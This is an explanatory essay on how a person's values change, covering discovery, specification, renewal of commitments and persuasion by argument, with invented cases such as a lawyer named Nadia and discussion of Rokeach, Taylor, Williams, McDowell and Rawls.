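# Changing one's values by rediscovery and by argument

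## What does it mean for a person's values to change?

A person's values are the lasting concerns that guide how they judge and act across many situations, such as honesty, justice, or the welfare of their family. Values are more stable than most mental states, but they do change over a lifetime, in at least two ways. Sometimes people discover a concern they already had, make it more definite, or return to it after letting it lapse. At other times they come to value something new because of an argument someone gives them. Many apparent changes in values are really something else, such as a new belief about the facts or a temporary low mood.

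### Values, preferences, facts and moods

In one of the most widely used accounts, *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs that are inseparable from feeling, concern desirable goals, and apply beyond any particular action or situation. This breadth distinguishes them from attitudes, which are usually about something specific. Disliking one's landlord is an attitude, while caring about fairness is a value because it applies to the landlord, the tax office and a game of cards. The philosopher Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, lists further features of Schwartz's theory. People use values as standards for judging actions and events, rank them by importance, and have to trade them off when two compete. They are rarely aware that their values influence everyday decisions, though they can become aware of them by reflecting.

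Schwartz built on Milton Rokeach, who in the 1970s held that everybody has the same 36 values and that people differ only in how they rank them. If Rokeach was right, nobody acquires an entirely new value, and someone who comes to care about equality has only ranked it higher than before. Most discussions of changing values don't need a claim this strong, but it is a useful reminder that a person can already hold a value to some degree before it affects how they act.

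A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks particular options, such as this job over that one, and it can change while the values behind it stay the same, often because the person learns a new fact. Suppose Nadia, a corporate lawyer, has long wanted tenants facing eviction to have someone to speak for them in court. Each year she gives part of her salary to a legal aid office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. She believes her gift can pay for 40 cases a year, and that she could take on 25 if she worked there herself. Let *p* be the probability that the office can actually turn her money into cases. If the number of tenants helped is all that matters to her in this choice, she should stay at the firm as long as 40*p* is greater than 25, which means *p* is above 0.625. At first she puts *p* at 0.9, so her gift is worth 36 expected cases and she stays. (The figures are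 invented.) Then she learns that the office has money in the bank but cannot find lawyers to hire. She lowers *p* to 0.1, which makes her gift worth 4 expected cases, and she leaves the firm to work at the office, with the same values she had before.

The same goes for things she values only as means. If Nadia cared about her salary because it was paying off her mother's mortgage, she may stop caring about it after the last payment, but she still values her mother's security for its own sake, as she did before. Rokeach made a related distinction between terminal values, which are desirable end states such as self-respect, and instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as courage, that help bring those end states about. The two distinctions don't quite match, since a person can value courage for its own sake as well as for what it achieves.

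News can also change a value outright. A lawyer whose colleague dies at his desk may stop caring about promotion. She already knew that people die, and she has learned nothing about promotion that makes it a worse means to anything she wants. The news caused the change without giving her a premise for it. So a change that began with information may be more than a change of belief.

Moods are harder to separate from values, because a long low mood can look just like the loss of a value. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe Barak, who for years works to settle tensions with his partner Abby, feels her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs when he decides what to do. Then he becomes seriously depressed and nearly all of this disappears, though he would still sincerely say that he values the partnership. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing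 something is just being sufficiently disposed to act, feel and deliberate in the ways characteristic of valuing it. Barak no longer has those dispositions to a sufficient degree, so he no longer values the partnership. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and normally causes those dispositions. Barak may therefore still value the partnership, with his depression blocking the state's usual effects.

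Jahn and Beck want philosophers to decide which account they are using, since the verdict on Barak depends on it. In practice, the verdict becomes easier to reach with time. If Barak's attention to Abby returns when his depression lifts, few people would say that he lost a value and later reacquired it.

### Why economists held tastes fixed

Economists have found changes like Nadia's resignation over the hiring problem the easiest to explain, and for a long time many of them tried to explain every change the same way. Rational choice theory, the standard account in economics of how people choose, derives what it would be rational for a person to do from her preferences. Dietrich and List, in *A model of non-informational preference change*, describe the usual assumption that a person's fundamental preferences are given and fixed, and that her ranking of the options changes only when she has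 learned something and updated her probabilities.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) defended an unusual reading of the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it to mean that tastes differ, and that once a dispute comes down to a difference in taste, there are no more reasons to give. Stigler and Becker preferred a reading on which tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, so one doesn't argue about them for the same reason that one doesn't argue about the Rocky Mountains. On both readings, argument doesn't give anyone a new taste.

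Their reason was mainly methodological. Economic theory doesn't constrain how tastes change, so an economist can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in taste without explaining it. Stigler and Becker called such assumptions "a convenient crutch". An economist who holds tastes fixed has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, whose effects the theory does constrain.

Stigler and Becker then took on cases that seemed to refute their view. The more good music some people hear, the more they want, which looks like a taste growing with exposure. They described it with an unchanging utility function, U = U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation a person enjoys and Z is everything else. People produce appreciation from the time they spend on music (*t*) and their skill as listeners (*S*), so M = M(*t*, *S*). Skill in turn depends on education and on how much appreciation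 a person has produced in the past. As skill builds up, an hour of listening yields more, so appreciation tends to become easier to produce and the listener consumes more of it, though U hasn't changed. With heroin, past use instead makes euphoria harder to produce. If the user doesn't cut back much on euphoria in response, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. They treated fashion similarly, arguing that people want social distinction and that only the clothes that confer it change.

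One could tell Nadia's story this way too. Years of occasional unpaid cases have made her good at them, so an hour in the housing court now gives her more satisfaction than it used to, and that is why she moves. It is hard to say what would refute this account. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. By that test they had some success, but they showed that an economist can fit a fixed-taste model to awkward cases, not that Nadia's mind works that way.

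Some decision theorists have since dropped the assumption that preferences are fixed, partly for technical reasons. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) consider keeping the assumption by describing options in such detail that every apparent change of preference becomes a change of information. They find that this requires two further assumptions. First, the person must already have given some probability to every outcome that later matters to her, so she can never have been unaware of one. That is a demanding assumption about someone who at twenty-five had never thought about what it is like to defend a stranger's home. Second, what she wants now must not conflict with what she will want later. But a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he would want the wine once inside, even though he expects to learn nothing new there.

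Dietrich and List propose instead that people form preferences by attending to some properties of the options and not others, and that their preferences can change when they attend to different properties. After suffering from gallstones, a person may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich. He may well have known all along which dishes were healthy and which were rich. Dietrich and List still assume that each person has a stable underlying ranking of combinations of properties, and whether people do is a question for psychology.

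### One resignation, told four ways

Suppose, then, that values can change, and that no news about the office's finances prompted Nadia to leave. She still hands in the same letter and starts the same job on the same Monday. There are at least four accounts of what happened beforehand.

In the first, Nadia discovers a value, meaning that she comes to recognise one that was already shaping her feelings and choices. For fifteen years she has worked on company mergers, taking an occasional unpaid case because her firm encourages it. Clearing out her files one weekend, she finds that she remembers the name of every unpaid client and hardly anything about the mergers. She had prepared for those clients' hearings late at night without resenting it. She had thought of herself as a deals lawyer who did some charitable work on the side, and now she sees that only the charitable work ever engaged her.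 Nadia had the dispositions for a value she would never have professed, the reverse of Barak, who professes a value but lacks the dispositions. On the surface-account, she valued this work all along. On the layer-account, whether she did depends on whether some part of her already represented it as valuable, which she can't prove from her files.

In the second version, she has always said sincerely that she believes in justice, but has never had to say what it involves. If pressed, she might have mentioned honest judges and clear rules, both of which a corporate lawyer can serve. Then she watches a man lose his flat in eleven minutes because he didn't know which form he needed, even though the judge was honest and the rules were clear. She comes to interpret her old belief as a belief that everyone who goes before a court should have a lawyer. She has sharpened a vague value into a more definite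 one, and it now requires something of her that it did not clearly require before. Her old belief had not already settled the answer, because she could have concluded instead that justice calls for simpler forms, and gone to work on law reform.

The third Nadia went to law school to do legal aid. She had debts, so she took the firm's offer and told her friends she would stay for two years. By thirty she had stopped mentioning the plan. At forty she comes across her old application essay, finds that she still agrees with it, and takes up the aim again. She is renewing a commitment, which is a value or aim that a person has taken on and treats as binding on later choices. Not every value is a commitment, since Nadia may love the sea without having bound herself to do anything about it. Renewal also takes more than remembering, because many people reread their old essays fondly and change nothing.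 She has to take up the aim with fresh conviction and let it guide her decisions again.

In the last version, Nadia has no earlier value to rediscover. She is generous to people she knows and has never felt that strangers were her concern. A colleague reminds her that she once spent a week saving a friend's brother, whom she had never met, from eviction. Nadia says she did it because he was about to lose his home and couldn't pay a lawyer. Her colleague replies that this is true of some stranger in the housing court every morning, and that if need was her reason then, it is just as much a reason to help someone she doesn't know. Nadia answers that she owes her friends things she doesn't owe everyone. That is true, but she had explained her help by the brother's need, not by the friendship, and she can't find a reply. Over the next few months, as she sits in on hearings, she comes to care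 about what happens to people whose names she has only just read on a list.

Nadia's colleague has used rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by offering reasons that the person can examine and reject. If he had worked on her guilt late at night, when she was too tired to think, hoping she would not look closely at the argument, that would have been manipulation, which bypasses a person's capacity to weigh reasons. Losing the argument is also separate from coming to care in this version, since Nadia might have conceded every step and still felt nothing for anyone on the list.

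An outside observer could not tell these four women apart by their resignations. They differ in what each valued beforehand and in what moved her.

### Changes by neither route

People's values also change without their recognising anything about themselves or hearing an argument, probably most often through slow drift. Nadia moves to a part of town where her neighbours are nurses and social workers, and five years later talk about bonuses bores her. The change is so gradual that she can only guess when it happened.

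Conditioning is learning by repeated association or reward. Imagine that the firm's partners praise Nadia warmly after every unpaid case and never after a merger. Her liking for the praise may spread to the work, until she wants the cases even when nobody is watching. This could feel a good deal like the first version of her story, and the difference lies in the order of events. In discovery the concern was there before she noticed it, whereas here the praise put it there. (A sceptic will ask where the concern in the first version came from, and it is a fair question.)

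Illness can affect a person's values in two ways. Depression may suppress a value that returns on recovery, as may have happened with Barak. A brain disease might instead leave Nadia indifferent to money and to her own future, so that she gives up a large salary. Her indifference may last and shape everything she does, but she didn't come to it by recognising or weighing anything.

Coercion usually doesn't change a person's values. If someone threatens to ruin Nadia unless she resigns, she resigns, but she would return to her job as soon as the threat ended. The threat has changed her options, and therefore whether she prefers to stay or leave. If it lasted for years, she might grow used to her new work and come to love it, but her values would then have changed through habit rather than through the threat alone.

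### Authenticity and autonomy

The conditioned Nadia's new value may lack authenticity, the property a value has when it is truly the person's own. Philosophers disagree about whether authenticity depends on how the person came by the value or on whether she now approves of it on reflection. Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own judgement, and a person can have authentic values without it. When Nadia resigns under a threat, the values she would rather act on may be entirely her own, but she has lost control over how she lives. When the partners have trained her with praise, no one is coercing her. She weighs up her offers and picks the legal aid office, and the doubt is about where her desire to work there came from.

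## How can people change by discovering, sharpening or renewing values they already hold?

People who discover, sharpen or renew a value start from something they already care about. Philosophers disagree about how much these people are finding out what they value and how much they are deciding it.

### Discovering a value

People often learn what they value from how they react. Suppose Omar inherits an orchard from his father, thinks of it as a chore, and sells it for a good price to a builder, who clears the trees. For months he drives the long way home to avoid seeing the land. His regret is evidence that he cared about something he has lost, but he can't tell from the regret alone what it was. He may miss the trees, feel that he let his father down, or suspect that he sold too cheaply.

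He can narrow this down by imagining a different sale. If he would feel just as bad at twice the price, money isn't the problem. If he would feel fine had the buyer kept the trees, he probably cared more about the trees than about owning them. He can also look at his past choices. He paid a tree surgeon in years when the orchard lost money, which is better evidence than a feeling because it cost him something and he did it more than once. The more situations a single concern explains, the more it looks like a value rather than a passing mood.

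So far Omar is studying himself much as a friend might study him. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that this is the wrong way to settle what one thinks or values. He starts from Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world politics and not about your own mind. Moran calls this transparency, meaning that you answer a question about your attitude by answering a question about its object. Omar should therefore ask whether old orchards are worth caring about, and in answering he makes up his mind. He can't pick whatever answer he likes, because he has to go by the reasons he can see.

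Moran accepts that people can learn about their attitudes from evidence, but he objects to stopping there. A patient may believe her analyst's claim that she feels betrayed, because it explains her behaviour well, and yet see nothing that anyone did to betray her. She then knows about her feeling only in the way she might know about a stranger's. Likewise, if Omar infers that he values old trees but can see no reason for anyone to care about them, he has learned something about his psychology that he may want to get over. The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin also leave room for decision. In *Dual Route to Value Change*, they say that values, unlike needs, involve an element of choice, and that people may decide how important some of them are.

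Moran's method doesn't work as well for the past. Omar wants to know whether he already cared about the trees when he sold them, but if he thinks afresh about whether orchards are worth keeping, he may start to value them only now. Nishi Shah and David Velleman make a similar point about belief in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005). Reasoning about a question can give you a new belief, so to find out what you already believed, you have to ask yourself the question and notice what answer comes before you start reasoning. Omar's detours are evidence of this kind, because he was making them before he had given the matter any thought. He can discover that he cared, but he still has to decide whether the trees are worth caring about, and Moran seems right that no amount of evidence about himself can settle that.

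### Strong evaluation and putting values into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor has a fuller account of what people are looking for when they ask what they value. He begins with Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes. Taylor divides the ways people judge their desires into weak and strong evaluation. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference with someone on a beach. When she chooses between vanilla and strawberry ice cream, she evaluates weakly, because she goes by what she feels like and regards neither flavour as worthier. When a child is drowning, she evaluates strongly, because she regards her desire to save the child as worthier than her desire to finish the ice cream. She also wants to be someone who acts on the first desire.

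On Taylor's view, strong evaluations are standards by which we judge what we want, and wanting or choosing them doesn't make them valid. If the woman stops liking vanilla, she no longer has a reason to choose it, but if she stopped caring about drowning children, she couldn't dismiss that as a change of taste. This suggests that Omar can ask not only what he misses, but also what he would think less of himself for no longer missing.

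People can rely on strong evaluations that they sincerely deny making. Taylor's main example is the classical utilitarian, who holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Meijer explains that utilitarians officially recognise only desires and pleasures, none higher than any other, yet treat sympathy for everyone as something people ought to feel. The sociologist Craig Calhoun, in *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation* (1991), reports Taylor's more general point that what people officially believe often doesn't fit what they need to make sense of their moral reactions. Taylor goes further and claims that nobody can live a recognisably human life without strong evaluation. Laitinen, in *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), defends this claim against counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston, but people can discover values they already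 hold even if the claim is false, as long as some people evaluate strongly without realising it.

Taylor also claims that putting a value into words, which he calls articulation, partly changes it. He imagines a man who is trying to stop overeating and sees the struggle as a matter of dignity. Someone then persuades him to see it as a question of how to get the most satisfaction overall. He no longer finds giving in degrading, only less satisfying in the long run, so the struggle feels different to him. Omar's choice of words could have a similar effect. If he says "I let my father down", he may feel guilty and start visiting the grave, whereas if he says "I care about old trees", he may plant some.

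Taylor argues that people can discover what they value even if describing a value changes it. The description has to be faithful to a person's largely inarticulate sense of what matters, and it can distort that sense. Suppose Omar decides that he cares about old trees and joins a group that looks after them. He finds the work dull and still avoids the road past the orchard. Then an aunt tells him that his father had always meant to sell the orchard, and Omar's regret over its sale disappears. His first description now seems wrong, which would make no sense if he had merely been inventing a value.

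Sometimes this test gives no answer. Omar might have found that either description suited him and that he could have lived by either. His regret would then have been real but too vague to be about the trees or about his father until he put it into words. Doing so would be better described as making his concern definite than as discovering it.

### Sharpening a value

In *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that in serious choices people deliberate about the ends themselves. Someone who has to choose between a demanding career and time with her children, for example, may know exactly what each option will bring about and still not know what to do. Kolnai rejected the view, often attributed to Aristotle, that people deliberate only about means, as a doctor asks how to heal but not whether to. If that were true, nobody could sharpen a value by thinking about it.

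David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76) that Aristotle had been misread, because the phrase translators had rendered as "means" also covers whatever would make up the end. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, has to work out what would count as interesting before she can look for trains, and she may do this partly by considering particular places. The thought of Naples may make her realise that she wants to be left alone with a book, so she starts looking at islands. She still wants an interesting holiday, but now she has a better idea of what that is.

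Henry Richardson made the idea precise in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). He assumes that most norms hold only generally speaking, so they allow exceptions that nobody has listed. Suppose Ruth, a doctor, accepts this norm:

*Generally speaking, doctors should tell patients the truth about their condition.*

A patient with advanced cancer tells Ruth that she doesn't want to hear any survival figures. Ruth also thinks that doctors should respect their patients' wishes. She could go with whichever norm feels weightier today, but she would be no wiser the next time they conflict. Instead she asks herself why she tells patients the truth. She concludes that she does it so that they can run their own lives, and she arrives at a more specific norm:

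*Generally speaking, doctors should tell patients the truth about their condition, in words they can follow, whenever they ask for it or need it to make a decision.*

Richardson sets four conditions for one norm to specify another, and Ruth's new norm meets them all.

1. The two norms must be of the same type. Both of Ruth's are requirements. If the new one had merely permitted doctors to tell the truth, it would have failed.
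2. Remove "generally speaking" from both, so that neither allows exceptions. Every act that carries out the new norm must then also carry out the old one. A doctor who clearly answers a patient's question about her condition is telling her the truth about it.
3. The new norm must add something of substance, such as when, how, why or to whom the thing is to be done. Ruth has added when and how.
4. The additions must be relevant to the old norm. "On weekdays" would fail.

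The second condition is the main difference between specifying a norm and replacing it. Suppose Ruth had settled on "tell patients whatever keeps their hopes up". A comforting lie would follow that norm but break the old one, so she would have replaced her norm. With the norm she did adopt, she still cares about telling the truth, but her duties have changed. She no longer has to press the figures on a patient who doesn't want them and doesn't need them for a decision, but she now has to find an interpreter for a patient who speaks little English, where she might once have handed him an accurate leaflet.

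The four conditions don't rule out bad specifications. "Tell patients the truth about their condition when the news is good" seems to pass them all, even though it removes an essential part of the norm. Richardson therefore also asks whether a new norm and the other things the person accepts fit together and support one another. The good-news version fails this test for Ruth, since patients need the truth to run their lives at least as much when the news is bad. But the result depends on her other commitments, and the same version might pass for a doctor who had only ever told the truth to cheer people up. The test can also leave several acceptable answers, as it did for Nadia, who could have gone into law reform. The person then has to choose how to sharpen the value, and two people who start from the same value can reasonably choose differently.

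### Renewing a commitment

A commitment can become routine even while a person does everything it seems to require. In *A Case for Irony* (2011), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes a teacher who is grading papers at home and begins to wonder what grading has to do with teaching. At first this is ordinary reflection, and he might decide to write longer comments or set better essays. Then he suddenly senses what it would be to really teach someone, and he can no longer see what his usual activities have to do with it.

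Lear calls this ironic experience. He takes the idea from Kierkegaard, who asked whether there was a single Christian in all of Christendom. The teacher is in effect asking whether there is a teacher among all the teachers. He no longer trusts that the ordinary practice lives up to the ideal, and this disturbs him so much because he is still committed to teaching. Unlike a colleague who might put down the same pile of papers because he had stopped caring, Lear's teacher wants more to do with teaching.

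The experience alone doesn't renew the teacher's commitment. He might be back in his old routine by Monday, or he might give up because he decides that nobody can really teach. He might also be judging grading too harshly, since students do learn from comments on their essays. To renew his commitment, he has to act on it again, and he will probably have to sharpen it too, because at the moment of disruption he has no idea what real teaching would require of him next.

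In *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun distinguishes a commitment from a strong attachment or a plan that keeps looking good. A woman who reviews her options every summer and always finds that teaching is still the best may teach for thirty years without being committed to it, because she would leave as soon as something better came up. To be committed, she would have to be prepared to stay with teaching when it required sacrifices or when other jobs looked attractive, and not to reopen the question each time.

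On this account, people can let a commitment lapse without losing any affection for what they were committed to. A teacher who still loves the classroom but reads the job advertisements every spring has stopped treating the question of whether to remain a teacher as closed, and to renew her commitment she would have to close it again. Calhoun doubts that everyone needs to live with such commitments. Some people live well with provisional plans, so renewing a commitment isn't always better than letting it go. Her view is compatible with Lear's, because the teacher he describes is questioning what being a teacher involves, not whether he should be one. Someone can keep asking what the role involves for life without weakening the commitment.

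### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

In all these accounts, people can change by noticing something about values they already have. Milton Rokeach, the psychologist who held that everyone has the same 36 values, tested whether an experimenter could bring this about. He tried to make people aware of inconsistencies they already had, expecting them to become dissatisfied with themselves and change their values as a result. Other researchers usually created an inconsistency instead, for example by getting people to act against their own attitudes.

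*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the main experiment, which Rokeach ran with students at Michigan State University. The students ranked 18 values by importance to them and guessed how other students at the university would rank them. The experimenter then showed them the combined ranking of 298 students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. He told them that this suggested students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students then said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and saw a second table, in which opponents of civil rights ranked freedom high and equality very low, while activists ranked equality above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to anyone's freedom but their own. Finally, the students compared their own rankings with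 these figures and said which they were satisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

Fifteen to seventeen months after this single session, the treated students had moved equality up by an average of 2.68 places, compared with 0.32 in the control group. They had also become more favourable to racial equality than the control group, and Rokeach found that they were more likely to join the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. The rankings are rough measures. When students rank the values twice, the median correlation between their two lists is between .61 and .80, and many people say they ranked the values more or less at random. But random error would affect both groups alike, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Students might also change their answers on a form to please an experimenter, but they are less likely to join an organisation for that reason.

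Later studies had mixed results. Waddell used the method to try to make black students at a southern university more militant, by presenting "a world at peace" as a rival to a "black value system". McLellan reports that the treated students' rankings differed from the control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, had more success. They had found that people who succeed in losing weight value wisdom more than happiness, compared with people who fail. They randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to compare their own rankings with this finding, to join a discussion group, or to receive no treatment, and those who compared their rankings lost more weight. In *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality*, a dissertation in sociology, self-confrontation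 changed a few values in one group but didn't produce the wider pattern of change that Schwartz's theory predicts.

Even where the method works, it is hard to tell whether people change because they discover an inconsistency. Copying their peers could explain why the treated students also ranked freedom higher, although the experimenter had hinted that students cared too much about their own freedom. It doesn't explain why they ranked equality higher, since their peers had ranked it eleventh, unless they were copying the activists. Or they may have changed because they disliked the suggestion that they were selfish.

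McLellan, who worked with Rokeach, tested which parts of the session mattered. He recruited 300 white students, of whom 287 completed the study, and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four versions of the session. One version was complete, and the other three each left out either the students' own rankings, the information about other students, or the experimenter's interpretation. Four weeks later, neither the version without information about others nor the version without the interpretation had significantly changed how much students valued equality or freedom. McLellan had predicted this because he thought people needed to see how others ranked the values before they would trust that words like "equality" captured what they cared about. He also thought that without the interpretation, they would avoid noticing an inconsistency that threatened their view of themselves.

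His explanation relies on his and Rokeach's assumption that nearly all the students saw themselves as fair-minded and egalitarian, and that their low ranking of equality contradicted this self-image. They never measured how the students saw themselves, and without that measure the theory can accommodate almost any result. For example, McLellan suggests that Waddell's students may not have changed because they didn't see themselves as opposed to peace. Hollen, in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, raised students' ranking of "a world of beauty" with an ordinary persuasive message, and the change was still there a month later in those he retested. McLellan replies that the message must have worked by showing the students a gap between this value and their view of themselves.

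McLellan insists that the experimenter doesn't persuade anyone and only helps students see what is already there. But students who saw the same figures and had to interpret them for themselves did not change significantly. They needed someone to tell them that people who rank freedom high and equality low may care only about their own freedom. That is a claim about what the rankings mean, which a student could have disputed. A student who accepted it and then ranked equality higher was responding to an argument as well as to a fact about himself.

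## How can an argument change what someone values?

An argument takes people from premises they accept to a conclusion they didn't accept before. Caring about something doesn't seem much like accepting a conclusion, so it isn't obvious how an argument could make anyone care about something new. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the eighteenth century, and more recently researchers have begun to test how arguments affect people outside academic philosophy.

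### Hume's challenge

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought that people reason either about how ideas relate, as in arithmetic, or about what causes what, and that neither kind of reasoning moves someone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle his debts, and if he didn't care about them, the total wouldn't move him to do anything. Hume also held that a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, so it can't be false. He concluded that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger isn't reasoning badly. In his view, an argument can at most correct a false belief behind a desire, such as the belief that a certain medicine will work.

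If he was right, Nadia's colleague might change her preferences by changing her beliefs, as the news about the legal aid office's hiring did, but couldn't argue her into a new value.

Hume gave argument a larger role in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He observed that some beautiful things please people at first sight, but that with many works of art people need a good deal of reasoning and comparison before they feel the right response. He thought moral feeling is often like this. Someone may feel nothing about prisoners in solitary confinement until a friend gets her to think through a single day without anyone to talk to. The friend has helped her see the prisoner's situation clearly enough to feel sympathy, without proving that she should care. On this view, an argument can lead to a new concern, provided the listener is already capable of the feeling it depends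 on.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams developed Hume's idea in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. He understood motives broadly, to include loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional response.

A route is sound only if it doesn't depend on a false belief. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. Like Kolnai and Wiggins, Williams thinks deliberation includes more than finding means to an end. For him, it also includes imagining an outcome so vividly that one starts or stops wanting it.

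Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army, because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams supposes that nothing else he cares about would lead him to enlist either. Williams argues roughly as follows:

1. If Owen has a reason to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason.
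2. He can't do so without a motive, and he has none, so he would have to acquire one.
3. For the family to be right, he would have to acquire it by thinking about the matter correctly.
4. But correct deliberation has to start from motives he already has, and none of them leads to the army.

Owen's father might make such a stirring speech that Owen enlists. For Williams, this would show that the father is a persuasive speaker, but not that Owen had been overlooking a reason to enlist. In a later essay, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams accepts that people can call the man selfish or brutal, but denies that he has a reason to treat her better if none of his existing motivations could lead him to do so.

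This leaves more room for argument than it may seem to. Even in the version where Nadia had never felt that strangers were her concern, she responded to the need of one stranger, her friend's brother. Her colleague could start his argument from that response, since it is among her motives. It is a separate question whether he would then be giving her a new value or only sharpening an old one.

### McDowell on conversion

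John McDowell replied to Williams in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995). He accepts for the sake of argument that no deliberation would take Owen from his present motives to the army, but he rejects the third step. Owen might come to see the matter correctly without having reasoned his way there. McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that people learn to recognise many reasons through their upbringing. Parents don't argue a small child into caring about unfairness. Argument may be unable to persuade an adult who missed that upbringing, and he may need something like conversion to see a reason that was there all along.

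Suppose a man hears jazz as noise. A friend plays him records for a year and tells him what to listen for, and one evening he hears what the musicians are doing. It would be odd to deny that he had been missing something, even though he didn't infer that the music was good from anything he had believed before.

A recruit to a cult may describe her conversion in the same way. McDowell answers that she now sees things wrongly and the jazz listener sees them rightly, but he doesn't think anyone can tell which is which from a standpoint outside all values. That may be true, but it is little help to someone who wonders which kind of conversion she has had.

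Williams made a different objection. He thought McDowell had described what a fully virtuous person would have reason to do, which can differ from what a particular person has reason to do. Someone who can't trust himself with drink has a reason to stay away from a party that a temperate person could safely enjoy. So a fact about how the best sort of person would respond isn't by itself a reason for Owen. Williams and McDowell agree that argument may fail to persuade Owen, but they disagree about whether he is making a mistake.

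### Forms of argument about values

Successful arguments about values usually start from something the listener already accepts. Some then show her that she is being inconsistent. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer argues that this is because we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This principle applies equally to a starving child in another country whom a donation would save. A reader who agrees about the pond but keeps her money has to find a relevant difference between the cases or change her mind about one of them. Hardly anyone decides that it is fine to let the child drown, but many people look for a difference, for instance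 that a passer-by meets one drowning child in a lifetime, whereas a donor can always save another. Singer accepts that his principle would require people to give far more than they do, but doesn't think this counts against it.

Other arguments use an analogy with a case that is easier to judge than the disputed one. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson asks the reader to imagine that music lovers have kidnapped a woman and connected her to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses her kidneys for nine months. Most people think she may unplug herself, though the violinist has a right to life. Thomson infers that a right to life doesn't include a right to use another person's body, and that this is also true for a foetus. Critics reply that pregnancy doesn't usually begin with a kidnapping, so the analogy may hold only for pregnancies that result from rape. Thomson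 offers further analogies for other pregnancies, and readers have to judge how close each one is.

A debunking argument casts doubt on a value by explaining where it came from. Suppose Hugh cares a great deal about speaking properly and looks down on northern accents. Then he learns that standard English grew largely out of the speech of London and the nearby counties, where the court and the money were. If the court had settled in York, he would probably find southern accents vulgar. He would have felt just as strongly about whichever accent he grew up admiring, so the strength of his feeling is no evidence that he is right. Once he sees this, he may stop caring about speaking properly.

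Showing where a value came from isn't enough to debunk it, though, because every value has a history. Hugh's parents also taught him that cruelty is wrong. To debunk a value, one has to show that people would have come to hold it whether or not there was a good reason to. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street applies this reasoning to a wide range of values. Natural selection, for example, would have led people to care about their children whatever the moral truth was. She is arguing against the view that values are true independently of what anyone cares about, not against caring about one's children. A debunking argument can also only take a value away. Hugh has lost his contempt for northern accents, but what he learned hasn't given him something else to care about.

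### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes how people can revise their principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other until they fit, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. He excludes from the starting judgements any that a person makes hesitantly, when she is upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer.

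Suppose Ines sits on a committee that awards one scholarship a year. She believes that it should go to the applicant with the highest marks, because they have earned it. She is also confident of two judgements:

- A girl who scored 88 while working night shifts should beat a boy who scored 90 with a private tutor.
- A gifted student who learns quickly should beat a classmate who worked twice as hard for a much lower mark.

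Ines's principle conflicts with her first judgement. She keeps the judgement, because she has nothing at stake and would judge any two similar applicants the same way, and gives up the principle. She replaces it with the principle that the committee should discount any advantage an applicant did nothing to earn. This discounts the tutor's help, but it also discounts the gifted student's gift, which he did nothing to earn. Ines considers giving up her second judgement and rewarding effort alone. Then she realises that people's willingness to work also depends a lot on their upbringing, as Rawls argued, and that discounting it too would leave her nothing to reward.

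So she gives up her second principle as well, and asks what was wrong with the tutored boy's 90. She decides the score made him look more promising than he was. That suggests a third principle, that the scholarship should go to whoever would gain most from the education. It fits both judgements, since a girl who can score 88 after a night shift would probably do very well with her evenings free.

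Ines also believes that the children of former students should have priority because the college is a kind of family. The new principle doesn't support this belief. This time she gives it up and keeps the principle, because her daughter will apply in two years and she doesn't trust her own judgement on the matter.

Ruth, the doctor who specified her norm about telling patients the truth, kept the old norm as part of the new one, whereas Ines has dropped hers. Ines used to think of the scholarship as a prize for merit, and she may now start to wonder whether she has been treating other things as prizes too, including her own salary.

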